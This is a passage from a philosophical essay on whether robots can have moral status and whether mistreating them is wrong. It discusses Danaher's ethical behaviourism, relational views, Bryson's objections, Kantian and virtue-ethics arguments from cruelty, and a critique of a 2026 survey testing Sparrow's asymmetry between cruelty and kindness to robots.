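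Smids doesn't put this in numbers, but probability theory lets us do so. We update the odds that the robot can feel by multiplying them by a ratio, which is how likely the scream is if the robot can feel divided by how likely it is if the robot can't. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with a 1% chance that it can feel, or odds of 1 to 99. Since its makers built it to scream when kicked, it will scream either way, so the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 1%. If the scream were 20 times as likely in a robot that can feel, the odds would rise to 20 to 99, or a chance of about 17%. Knowing how the robot was designed keeps the ratio close to 1, and knowing what it is made of, including that it has no nerves, keeps the starting odds low.

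Danaher had already replied to a similar argument by Hauskeller (2017). He says humans can have designers too, since parents may one day choose their children's genes, and nobody would deny a child moral status because of that. He also imagines someone who learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien from the Andromeda galaxy with a silicon-based body. He thinks it would be remarkably cruel to conclude that the spouse no longer matters.

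These examples show that neither origin nor material decides moral status, but Smids claims only that they are evidence of whether a being can feel. As far as we know, nobody built the alien to act as if it loved its spouse, so love is still the best explanation for its twenty years of affection. If a company had instead built the spouse to keep a customer happy and programmed every loving remark, the customer would have good reason to wonder whether the spouse had ever loved him, even if he continued to treat it well.

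Danaher also considers whether many small differences between robots and humans could together justify treating them differently. He doubts it, because differences that are each morally irrelevant can't add up to a relevant one. But differences can add up as evidence. A robot's programming, its lack of nerves and its maker's commercial motives might each be a weak reason to doubt that it feels, and together be a strong one.

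A better reply for Danaher is that his definition of behaviour includes brain activity, because scientists can observe and record it. He could include the processes inside a robot for the same reason and then accept much of Smids's evidence. But then what goes on inside the robot would matter after all. Danaher insists that outward behaviour still comes first, since neuroscientists learn which brain activity accompanies pleasure only by asking people in scanners what they feel. That doesn't follow, because people first checked thermometers against what felt hot or cold, and now they trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

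Smids's objection is strongest for robots whose makers programmed the behaviour. Danaher points out that machine learning may produce robots that don't serve any clearly interpretable purpose. Suppose a robot began to protect a damaged leg, avoided the place where it had fallen and gave up other goals to keep the leg safe, though nobody had trained it to act hurt. Its makers' intentions wouldn't explain this so easily. However, a robot that learns from human speech may complain of pain because people do. Behaviour is therefore better evidence of feeling when neither programming nor imitation can explain it. The pleas in the experiments with Nao and Robovie don't meet this standard, because researchers scripted or controlled them.

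Smids also argues that Danaher can't remain neutral about what moral status depends on. Danaher says a robot can match an adult human without sweating or fidgeting, because cognitive behaviour is what matters. But he can only single out cognitive behaviour if he assumes humans have moral status because of their cognitive abilities. Smids imagines a robot that finds food like a hamster, roars like a lion when someone hits it and wags its tail like a dog. No real animal behaves like this, so there is nothing to compare the robot with, even though it might feel as much as a robot dog does.

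The standard a robot must meet to be owed moral consideration depends on which beings we compare it with. Danaher thinks that if it is better to include too many beings than too few, a robot may only need to match a chicken, a mouse or a person with severe disabilities. He suggests that robots may soon do so, if they haven't already, but leaves that question to detailed investigation. He expects some people to find the comparison with disabled people insulting and says that his argument also works with animals alone.

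Comparing robots to disabled people also raises a logical problem. We judge that a severely disabled person matters because we know she is human, not because of how much she can do. Smids says we only need to see enough human behaviour to confirm that she is human. If a shared lack of behaviour were enough for a match, a parked car would match a patient in a coma. Danaher can answer that behaviour counts only if it justifies our duties to a being, but most of our reasons for caring about the patient don't come from her behaviour.

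### The relational approach

Danaher keeps the idea that moral status depends on a being's properties, but makes it easier to prove that a robot has them. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel reject the idea itself. *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?* discusses both approaches as forms of minimalism, and neither requires anyone to look inside the robot. The relational argument runs roughly as follows:

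1. We can't establish which inner properties matter morally, or whether a being has them, independently of our relations with it.
2. What we can know is how the being appears to us and what part it plays in our lives.
3. Therefore, moral status arises from these relations, and a robot can acquire it through them.

In a 2010 passage that Sætra quotes, Coeckelbergh proposes that we stop requiring certain knowledge of a robot's real features and instead consider its features "as they appear to us" in a particular relation and social setting. In *The Moral Standing of Machines* (2013), Coeckelbergh developed this into a critique of the property-based view he calls the standard approach. He focuses on moral relations and on what makes it possible for people to ascribe moral status at all. Gunkel, in *Robot rights*, criticises a debate between the philosophers Thomas Metzinger and Tim Crane for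 assuming that intrinsic properties such as consciousness determine the moral worth of AI.

Danaher writes that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we live among others who intrude on us and demand a moral response. In responding, we come to see some of them as having a "face", meaning that they belong to the moral community. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel suggest that animals acquire a face partly when people name them and take them into their homes. For example, a farmer who sends nameless pigs to slaughter may refuse to eat the one his daughter calls Rosie.

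Sætra objects that the relational approach is still centred on humans, although its supporters present it as a way to move beyond this. On their view, a robot's status depends entirely on how humans perceive and treat it, and what happens inside the robot is irrelevant. Sætra calls these relations one-sided. He doesn't think a human-centred theory is necessarily bad, so his objection removes one of the approach's supposed advantages without refuting it.

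His next objection is that an account based on relations still depends on properties. People respond to a robot because of its eyes, voice and movements, and designers choose these features for that purpose. If a woman grows fond of her Paro, a robotic seal, and only actual relations count, she owes that Paro something but owes nothing to an identical one in the next room. If it is enough that people can form such a relation, then every Paro has moral status, but because of properties that all Paros share.

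Sætra also asks whose relations count. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball, and many children are devoted to a blanket. If such attachments create moral status, volleyballs and blankets can have it, and if only some do, somebody has to decide which ones and by what standard.

A more serious worry is that the approach makes moral status depend on prejudice. If moral status arises from how people treat a being, people whom a society despises seem to have less of it. Slave owners would then have been right about the status of the people they enslaved. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel make a similar charge against the approach based on properties, arguing that it relies on inherited ideas about which properties matter and that people once used such ideas to exclude women and slaves. This is a fair criticism of how people have used properties. But enslaved people had the same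 capacity for pain and the same intelligence as their owners, and opponents of slavery could point this out. It is less clear what they could have pointed to if status depended on relations, since the relation itself was what was wrong.

Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could reply that they don't approve of every existing relation. On a view inspired by Levinas, a slave owner fails to respond to someone who makes a moral demand on him, and his failure doesn't cancel the demand. This is a good answer, but it means the enslaved person has a claim that doesn't depend on how the owner sees or treats him. If that claim comes from his ability to suffer, moral status depends on a property after all. If it comes from other people's relations with him, someone everybody rejects would have no claim.

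Another possible reply is that the relational approach only explains how people come to give moral consideration. Coeckelbergh's interest in the conditions for ascribing status fits this reading. The charge of prejudice then no longer holds, since someone can explain how a society excludes people without endorsing the exclusion. But the approach also no longer shows what anyone owes a robot. Danaher says that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel don't intend the approach to give clear guidance on how to treat animals and machines. He also finds it hard to believe that a robot that behaved just like a human would matter less if it had no name.

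### The case against robot rights

Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist, points out that people don't have to create robots to which they owe anything. Her argument is roughly:

1. People decide what kinds of robots to build.
2. If they build robots to which they owe something, these obligations will compete with what they owe each other.
3. They wrong nobody by not building such robots.
4. Therefore, they should not build them.

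Smids cites Bryson's concern that people might spend resources on robots that other humans need more. Sætra takes Bryson's proposal that robots should be slaves to mean that robots are useful to humans but have no moral worth of their own. This could describe existing robots, or it could be a rule for designing future ones.

A rule against designing robots with moral status doesn't settle what people would owe such a robot if somebody built one anyway. Owning the robot wouldn't remove the obligation. As Danaher points out, people own animals, and laws still forbid cruelty to them. People also once owned other people, and the right response was to end the ownership, not to deny that slaves mattered. Nor would it be acceptable to harm the robot because it was easy to repair. Danaher replies that cochlear implants don't make it acceptable to deafen someone.

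Bryson's supporters can answer that these are further reasons not to build such a robot. But to follow her advice, manufacturers must know which robots would have moral status. A company can't be sure to avoid making a vacuum cleaner that feels unless it knows what feeling requires, though it can easily avoid making one that begs for its life. Danaher therefore considers what people would owe to robots they create, and suggests that they may have a duty of "procreative beneficence", a term from bioethics for the idea that parents should try to have the child with the best prospects in life.

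Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk object to the debate itself. In two papers from 2020 that Sætra discusses, they argue for talking about human welfare instead of robot rights. Their argument is roughly:

1. Attention and resources for the ethics of AI are limited.
2. People whom AI harms need more of both.
3. The debate about robot rights takes some of both away from them.
4. Therefore, people should discuss human welfare instead.

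Sætra replies that this wrongly assumes a "hierarchy of ethics", in which all researchers should work on whatever the critics consider most important. He notes that environmentalists have faced similar accusations of caring about nature at the expense of people. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that nobody should study the moral status of robots while people are suffering, since the same reasoning would rule out much other research. But the debate could still do harm in particular cases.

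Sophia, a robot with a human-like face made by Hanson Robotics, may be one of these cases. Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship in October 2017, which many people saw as a marketing stunt. Danaher reports that Bryson called the move insulting because the Saudi government did not recognise the full rights of many humans, particularly women and migrant workers. One publicity stunt doesn't show that philosophical debate about robots generally takes attention away from people. Researchers could test this by checking whether funding for, or news coverage of, people harmed by AI falls when interest in robot rights rises.

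Even if Birhane and van Dijk are right about the effects of the debate, this doesn't show that robots lack moral status. A society can have good reasons to put off a question about its obligations and still have those obligations.

### From what people judge to what they owe

Viewers disapproved of the gang's attack on Atlas, and many children disapproved of shutting Robovie in the closet. It does not follow from these judgments alone that people owe robots better treatment. That conclusion also requires a premise about how moral judgments relate to moral status, and philosophers disagree about that premise.

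Those who think moral status depends on sentience can use these judgments as evidence only if people tend to judge harm more harshly when the robot is more likely to feel. There is little sign of this. A human-looking face makes a threat seem worse, although it doesn't show whether a machine can feel. Adults wanted Matt punished for attacking a robot, though most thought he hadn't hurt it. Smids cites Sherry Turkle's observation that robots "push our Darwinian buttons". When a robot makes eye contact, people respond to it as if it were a social being, even shortly after someone has explained how it works. Such responses are a more reliable guide to feeling in animals, whose cries usually accompany feelings, than in machines, which can be designed to cry without feeling anything.

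Some judgments, however, are considered rather than reflexive. The 14-year-old who thought a programmed robot could be sad had considered the role of the code. Philosophers also rely on considered judgments, as Danaher does when he appeals to our intuitions about the alien spouse. A child's argument might be correct and worth examining, but agreement from many other children doesn't make it stronger.

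Danaher says ethical behaviourism is not an empirical thesis. For him, the question is whether a robot really behaves like a being with moral status, and onlookers can be wrong about that. He warns that some people won't check carefully whether the behaviour is consistent. Participants who saw a picture or a short video had no chance to check, and most of the children who met Robovie never suspected its hidden operator. Danaher can still use evidence about how people judge humans and animals, because his comparison begins with behaviour that people already accept as a reason for moral duties. Studies of why people object to harming dogs might therefore be more useful to him than studies of why they object to harming robots.

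On the relational approach, people's judgments might themselves help to give a robot moral status, so supporters of this approach can infer the most from those judgments. But people disagree about robots and don't always act on their sympathies. Some of the students who hit the crawling robot with a hammer called it innocent. The same robot could have moral status or lack it, depending on whether status comes from what people say, feel or do. If Coeckelbergh and Gunkel only want to explain how people include or exclude robots, this disagreement isn't a problem for them, but then they can't infer from their explanation what anyone owes the robots.

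Bryson, Birhane and van Dijk can treat the same evidence as a warning that people may put robots before humans. The study in LMU Munich's press release gives some support for this, because participants became less willing to sacrifice a robot for injured people when it was made to seem more human. The choice was hypothetical, but sparing the robot at the expense of injured people is the kind of mistake Bryson and Smids fear. The result is a reason to be careful about making robots seem human, though it doesn't show that no robot could have moral status.

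Some people object to cruelty because of what it does to the person who commits it. They could be right even if nobody ever owed a robot anything for its own sake.

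## Whether mistreating a robot is wrong because of what it does to people

Immanuel Kant objected to cruelty to animals because of its effect on people. He thought people have duties only to rational beings, so a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog. But Kant thought the man still acts badly, because he damages his own humanity and "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, quotes this passage and criticises those who extend its argument to robots.

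The best-known of them is Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. According to Selinger, in *How we treat animals will inform our future with robots*, she proposed giving robots some legal protections because people become attached to them so easily. Her indirect argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People respond to social robots much as they respond to living things.
2. People who are cruel to things that seem alive are likely to become crueller to one another.
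3. People have good reason to prevent this.
4. Therefore, they have good reason to prevent cruelty to social robots, even if the robots feel nothing.

This is the causal form of the argument. *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (Zuckerman, 2013) describes a talk in which Darling mentioned another claim of Kant's, that we can judge a man's heart by how he treats animals. In this expressive form of the argument, cruelty to a robot is bad because it shows bad character, even if it has no consequences.

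The two forms lead to different conclusions about a man who torments a robot on the last day of his life. He has no time to become crueller to anyone, so only the expressive form gives a reason to object. Their conclusions would also differ if tormenting robots helped people work off their aggression, as some have claimed, because the causal form would then imply that people should do it.

People can also wrong one another by mistreating a robot. Zuckerman reports that Darling asked whether abusing a robot is a form of abuse if it hurts someone who cares about the robot. Someone who smashes a dementia patient's robotic seal in front of her wrongs the patient. But this kind of harm doesn't explain what could be wrong with tormenting a robot that nobody else cares about.

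### Whether cruelty spreads from robots to people

Darling's evidence for the causal form comes mostly from animals. Some US states investigate a household for child abuse when somebody reports animal abuse there, because the two often occur together. Sweeney replies that this is only a correlation. A violent man may hit both his dog and his child without one leading to the other. The correlation still helps social workers decide where to look, but it doesn't show that stopping the man from hitting the dog would make the child safer.

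Even if cruelty to animals did make people crueller, cruelty to robots might not. As Sweeney points out, we believe that a dog yelps because it is in pain, but we don't believe this of a robot. Someone who kicks a dog has to disregard suffering he believes is real, and this disregard could become a habit, whereas someone who kicks a robot may have nothing to disregard. On the other hand, people may get used to screams and flinching, whatever causes them. The causal form of the argument is much more plausible if people become hardened through reflexes rather than beliefs.

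David Levy, who also argues for robot rights, worries that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it may come to think this is an acceptable way to treat people. Sweeney answers that children also see their parents hit a laptop when it crashes, and nobody expects them to conclude that hitting people is fine. Her comparison works only if children see robots as more like laptops than like people. Many of the children who met Robovie did not, so Levy's worry is more serious for young children than for adults.

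The little direct evidence that Sweeney cites points the other way. Hiniker and colleagues (2021) found that ways of talking that children had practised with artificial agents did not seem to carry over into their conversations with people. This suggests that children can keep the two separate, but the study concerned conversational habits, and cruelty might carry over even if those habits don't. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) think that mistreating robots does corrupt people, but they acknowledged in *Sympathy for Dolores* that systematic long-term studies were still lacking.

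Sweeney also gives a reason to expect little effect. She thinks of a social robot as a machine with a fictional character laid over it, which is close to Clark and Fischer's idea that robots depict characters. People leave a sad film in tears and are laughing a few minutes later, and she expects distress at a damaged robot to fade just as quickly. But film audiences only watch, while the causal form is mainly about people who do the hitting themselves, perhaps every day, and habits come from repeated action.

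Darling gave workshop participants small robotic dinosaurs and told them to hit or damage the toys, which made the participants visibly uncomfortable. If Kant's mechanism works for robots, this discomfort should fade with practice, and people should then become less sensitive to human suffering. A researcher could test both predictions by randomly assigning people to be rude or polite to a household robot for several months. Observers who didn't know who had been rude could then rate how each person treated a clumsy stranger. Because the experiment would make some participants worse people if the causal form is right, it would have to use rudeness instead of violence.

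### What violent video games can show

The dispute over violent video games raises the same question, since players also act out violence on something that cannot suffer. Sparrow (2020) writes in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots* that many social psychologists think violent media make people more violent, while many scholars of games and culture see little or no evidence of this and emphasise that no effect shows up in national rates of violent crime.

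Both sides could be partly right. Games might make players slightly more hostile without leading them to commit crimes, and crime rates depend on so many other things that researchers could easily miss a small effect.

The answer for games won't settle the question for robots. A player presses buttons, usually to win, while someone who beats a robot makes the same movements as someone who beats a person. Darling has argued that robots influence behaviour more than other media do because they have bodies. If she is right, finding that games have harmful effects would make it more likely that beating robots does too, but finding that games are harmless wouldn't show that beating robots is harmless.

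Sparrow points out that roboticists can't easily deny that robots influence people, because many roboticists want to use robots for teaching. If children can learn from a robot, they can presumably learn bad things from one too. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks robots have no lasting influence. But a child can learn French vocabulary from a robot without learning how to treat her sister, so robots' success in the classroom is weak evidence that cruelty to robots would lead to cruelty to people.

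### What cruelty to a robot shows about a person

Because the dispute over media violence seems so hard to settle, Sparrow looks for an argument that doesn't depend on it. He finds one in virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle and judges actions by whether they come from good character traits (virtues), such as kindness and courage, or bad ones (vices), such as cruelty.

Sparrow offers three examples. A man flies into a rage at a lifelike robot dog that cowers and cries, and "kills" it with a baseball bat. Another man owns a white robot butler, which he treats politely, and a black one, which he swears at and beats. Your former partner builds a robot that looks like you and sexually assaults it. Most people will probably think all three do something wrong, even though they own the robots and the robots feel nothing. Sparrow's explanation is that vices consist partly of feelings and fantasies.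 He argues that only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" a robot, so the enjoyment is enough to make the act vicious.

The examples are persuasive, but two of them are persuasive partly because they involve attitudes toward real people. The man with the butlers seems to despise black people, and the former partner seems to want to degrade you. Each man's attitude would be just as bad if he owned no robot. It is less clear that the man in the dog example wants any real creature to suffer.

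Many gentle people enjoy violent films and games, so enjoying pretend suffering can't always be a sign of cruelty. Sparrow could answer that they enjoy the plot or the challenge, not the suffering. That would also explain why the Boston Dynamics engineer who kicked Spot to test its balance need not be cruel. But then onlookers can't judge someone's character from seeing him kick a robot unless they also know why he did it.

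Some evidence suggests that people's treatment of robots reflects their character. In an article on MIT's alumni website, Darling describes a study in which people with little empathic concern for others treated a robot differently from people with a lot. She concludes that researchers can use robots to measure empathy. But a difference between groups doesn't make a robot a reliable test of any one person. The finding also doesn't support the claim that treatment of robots affects character, because the participants' empathy may have shaped how they treated the robot.

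#### Robots that treat everyone as a master

Cappuccio and colleagues combine the two forms. They hold that mistreating a robot both expresses a bad character and makes it worse. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Social robots evoke the same habits and feelings that people have toward one another.
2. Habits and feelings shape a person's character more than explicit beliefs do.
3. Therefore, someone who regularly mistreats a social robot practises cruelty or arrogance, even if he knows that the robot is a machine.

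Cappuccio and colleagues reject the objection that a sensible person, knowing a robot isn't human, can mistreat it without becoming worse toward humans. They argue that this knowledge doesn't protect his character, because the feelings arise before he reflects on them. They also think suppressing these feelings by force is neither virtuous nor effective.

To explain why people should worry about robots and not about cars or toasters, they turn to recognition theory, according to which people's sense of who they are depends on how others acknowledge them. Unlike a car, a social robot appears to acknowledge its owner, and it treats him as a master whether or not he has the wisdom or accountability people usually expect of someone in authority. If the robot never objects, he may come to feel entitled to obedience and expect it from people too.

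This is plausible, but Cappuccio and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for it. Their theory also explains something slightly different from what they set out to explain. If the robot's obedience corrupts its owner, politely ordering it about all day could be worse for him than kicking it once in a temper. The remedy might then be a robot that sometimes refuses or complains, as Robovie did, rather than a rule against hitting robots.

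Cappuccio and colleagues call robots moral patients and think people should give them moral consideration for the sake of people's own character. They don't think robots have rights or can be harmed in the way a person can. Their reason for giving robots moral consideration is compatible with robots having no moral status.

#### Whether people can wrong themselves

Friedman (2020) argues in *Human-Robot Moral Relations* that someone who mistreats a social robot may be both the moral agent and the moral patient of the act, because it may morally harm the person who commits it. In her account, the robot is only a *perceived* moral patient, so people can discuss how they should treat robots without first settling whether robots can be conscious.

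However, we usually leave people free to harm themselves. If a man ruins his lungs by smoking alone, his friends may regret it, but they have little reason to be indignant. Many onlookers are indignant when somebody torments a robot, and Friedman's view can justify this only if harming one's character is different from harming one's lungs. It may well be different, because other people have to live with a cruel man. But then the objection is partly about what he might do to them, so the causal form of the argument has to be true as well.

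Friedman's argument also relies on people perceiving consciousness in robots. Adults mostly deny that robots can feel, at least when researchers ask them. Children attribute far more feeling to robots, so the moral harm may be greater for them.

Sweeney thinks none of this justifies a law. She agrees with John Stuart Mill that a state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and notes that nobody would ban beheading teddy bears, however distasteful it is. She also worries that such laws would hold back the use of social robots in care. Her objection applies to Darling's legal proposal but not to Sparrow, who only wants to criticise cruel people.

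### Real cruelty but no real kindness

Sparrow thinks that people can show real vices, such as cruelty, in how they treat robots, but not real virtues. He imagines somebody who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for walks, gives it treats and speaks to it gently, and he sees nothing admirable in this. He offers two explanations for the asymmetry.

People are generally more suspicious of apparent virtue than of apparent vice. This matters most when an action fails. We think a hopelessly incompetent attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but we don't think a hopeless attempt to help is nearly as good as helping. Kindness to a robot can never benefit the robot, so it resembles a hopeless attempt to help, while cruelty resembles a hopeless attempt to hurt.

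Sparrow's second explanation relies on practical wisdom, which in Aristotle's ethics means understanding what is good in life and how to act on it in a given situation. Every virtue requires this wisdom, but cruelty doesn't. Practical wisdom includes knowing how the world works, so a wise person knows that a robot can't benefit from kindness and directs her kindness at creatures that can.

Sparrow allows two exceptions. A person who winces when someone kicks a robot dog may be showing real concern for dogs. A person who rescues a robot because she reasonably mistakes it for an animal may be showing real kindness, though Sparrow thinks robots convincing enough to cause that mistake are a long way off.

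Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, disputes both explanations. Even if people are quicker to condemn than to praise, he argues, this doesn't show that they should be. Perhaps they ought to praise kindness more, including kindness to robots. He also argues that vice, like virtue, requires practical wisdom. Someone who deliberately does wrong has to know what will do damage and that it is wrong. Someone who doesn't know this has made a mistake, and it would be unfair to call them vicious.

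This second reply only partly succeeds. A torturer needs to know what hurts, but Aristotle distinguished such cleverness from practical wisdom, which also requires pursuing good ends. Sparrow can therefore agree that cruel people need some knowledge and still deny that they need wisdom.

The comparison with attempted murder is easier to challenge. Someone who shoots at an empty bed, believing that his enemy is asleep in it, has attempted murder, but someone who stabs a shop-window dummy, knowing what it is, has not. Most people who mistreat a robot know that it is a robot, so they aren't trying and failing to cause pain. By the same reasoning, a woman who pats her robot dog, knowing that it is a robot, doesn't misunderstand the world, so she doesn't lack practical wisdom in that sense.

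Sparrow could still defend the asymmetry without comparing cruelty to a failed attempt. Cruelty consists partly of enjoying suffering, and a person can enjoy suffering that is only pretend. Kindness aims to make someone better off, which is impossible if the creature is only pretend. Cruelty to a robot would then have part of what makes cruelty bad, while kindness to a robot would lack most of what makes kindness good. This seems to be the best case for his view, but it depends on his claim that enjoying pretend suffering is itself a vice.

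Coeckelbergh also suggests that people could use robots to practise kindness, as pilots use a simulator to practise flying. Sparrow doesn't rule this out, but he argues that the practice isn't itself kindness, just as a pilot in a simulator isn't transporting anyone. Whether the practice makes people kinder is another causal question. A flight simulator teaches pilots because it responds to mistakes as an aircraft would. A robot dog that wags its tail no matter how it's treated can't teach its owner to notice what a real dog needs.

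### A survey that tested the asymmetry

Sparrow regretted that he had not run an experiment to find out how many people share his intuitions. In *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first empirical test. They wrote 40 vignettes about people and robots, one for each combination of four virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance) and ten levels of moral permissibility. At the lowest level, Paul knocks his robot assistant down and kicks it out into the rain. At the highest, Zoe runs back into a burning building to fetch her robot's broken arm.

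The 146 participants, all adults in the United States, each read the four vignettes at one level. They rated the person's virtue on 24 items, then answered three questions about how permissible, right and praiseworthy the behaviour was. Wang and colleagues averaged these three answers into a permissibility score and fitted various curves to see how virtue ratings rose with permissibility. If Sparrow is right about how people judge, the curve should rise steeply across the cruel acts and flatten across the kind ones.

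A cubic curve fitted the ratings best. For courage, it explained 54.5% of the variation, compared with 48.9% for a straight line. Wang and colleagues class cubic curves as symmetrical, so they conclude that participants praised kindness to robots as much as they condemned cruelty.

The type of curve can't establish this. A cubic is symmetrical around one point, but that point can lie anywhere on the scale. Wang and colleagues also class quadratic curves as symmetrical, although a quadratic can have exactly the shape that Sparrow's view predicts. However, the quadratic hardly improved on the straight line (49.2% against 48.9% for courage, with similarly small gains for the other virtues). This suggests that the relationship has little overall bend, which supports their conclusion.

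As another check, the table pairs each level of bad behaviour with the corresponding level of good behaviour and shows how far the average virtue ratings lie from 5.5, the middle of the scale. The averages across all four virtues are calculated from the published figures.

| Levels compared | Rating at the lower level | Rating at the higher level | Points below the middle | Points above the middle |
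|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 and 9 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 and 8 | 4.6 | 7.7 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 and 7 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 and 6 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

At the extremes, participants condemned and praised equally. At every other level, they praised more than they condemned, which is the opposite of what Sparrow's intuitions suggest. But this comparison assumes that behaviour at level 3 is as bad as behaviour at level 8 is good, and nothing in the experiment establishes that. People may also rate strangers as fairly virtuous by default.

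#### Problems with the measures

The curves have a similar problem, because Wang and colleagues compared one moral judgment with another, and both could contain the asymmetry. If people condemned cruelty to robots more strongly than they praised kindness, both when rating the person and when rating the behaviour, the two sets of ratings would still rise together in a straight line. To detect the asymmetry, a researcher needs to measure the size of the good or bad act without relying on praise or condemnation.

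The permissibility score also appears unreliable. Its Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to related questions agree, was 0.288, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. This may be because the answer options ran from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which makes little sense for a question such as how right or wrong something is.

It is unclear how much this harmed the results, because the published figures are hard to reconcile. A score's reliability normally limits how strongly it can correlate with anything else, so with an alpha of 0.288, the permissibility score should correlate with courage at no more than about 0.53. The published correlation is 0.70. The alpha may be a mistake, or it may underestimate the score's reliability. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, the shape of the curves is weak evidence for either side.

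The virtue ratings have the opposite problem, because they correlate too strongly with each other. The alpha for all 24 items was 0.987, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that participants seem to have judged people simply as good or bad. The items, such as whether Sam seeks advice before important decisions, come from a questionnaire about personal strengths. A few concern helping others, but none mentions kindness or cruelty. Participants even rated Zoe above the middle of the scale for prudence after she ran into a fire for a robot's arm, although Wang and colleagues remark that it may be reckless to risk one's life for an inanimate object.

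#### Robots without a human comparison

Many of the vignettes are not really about kindness or cruelty to robots. In one vignette about bad behavior, Emma ignores safety warnings and a robot injures a human worker. In one about good behavior, Ben pays for his shopping even though a faulty robot cashier offers to pay him. Participants could condemn Emma and praise Ben without any thought for the robot.

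No participants read the same stories with a human in the robot's place. Sparrow thinks kindness is a virtue when shown to people but not when shown to robots, so replacing a human with a robot should reduce praise more than condemnation. That prediction can't be tested without a human version of the stories. The avatar experiment included a human version, and its results don't support his prediction, because the robotic face reduced condemnation of the taser more than approval of the flower, although participants were judging actions rather than character.

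#### What a survey could refute

A better survey could show that Sparrow is wrong about how people judge. His experience presenting his intuitions at conferences leads him to believe they are reasonably widely shared, but a survey is a much better way to find out. His first explanation also starts from a claim about how people ordinarily judge virtue and vice.

His main claim, however, is that people *shouldn't* see virtue in kindness to robots. If most people admire Zoe, he can answer that they are wrong, just as Coeckelbergh can say that people ought to praise more than they do. The argument from practical wisdom doesn't rely on what most people think.

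A survey could still weaken Sparrow's position. He writes mainly for readers who share his intuitions, and he starts from those intuitions and looks for principles to justify them. If few people shared them, there would be less reason to look for such principles. But finding the asymmetry in a survey wouldn't show that Sparrow is right about virtue, because people generally react more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

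Researchers could test whether people's judgments follow Sparrow's reasons. Participants might read about a woman who wades into a cold pond to rescue a struggling dog. The dog is either real, a robot that she knows is a robot, or a robot so lifelike that nobody could have known. If people judge as Sparrow does, they should admire her almost as much for the reasonable mistake as for saving a real dog, and hardly at all when she knows it is a robot. In a matching set of stories, a man would hold the dog under water for fun, and they should think him cruel in every version.
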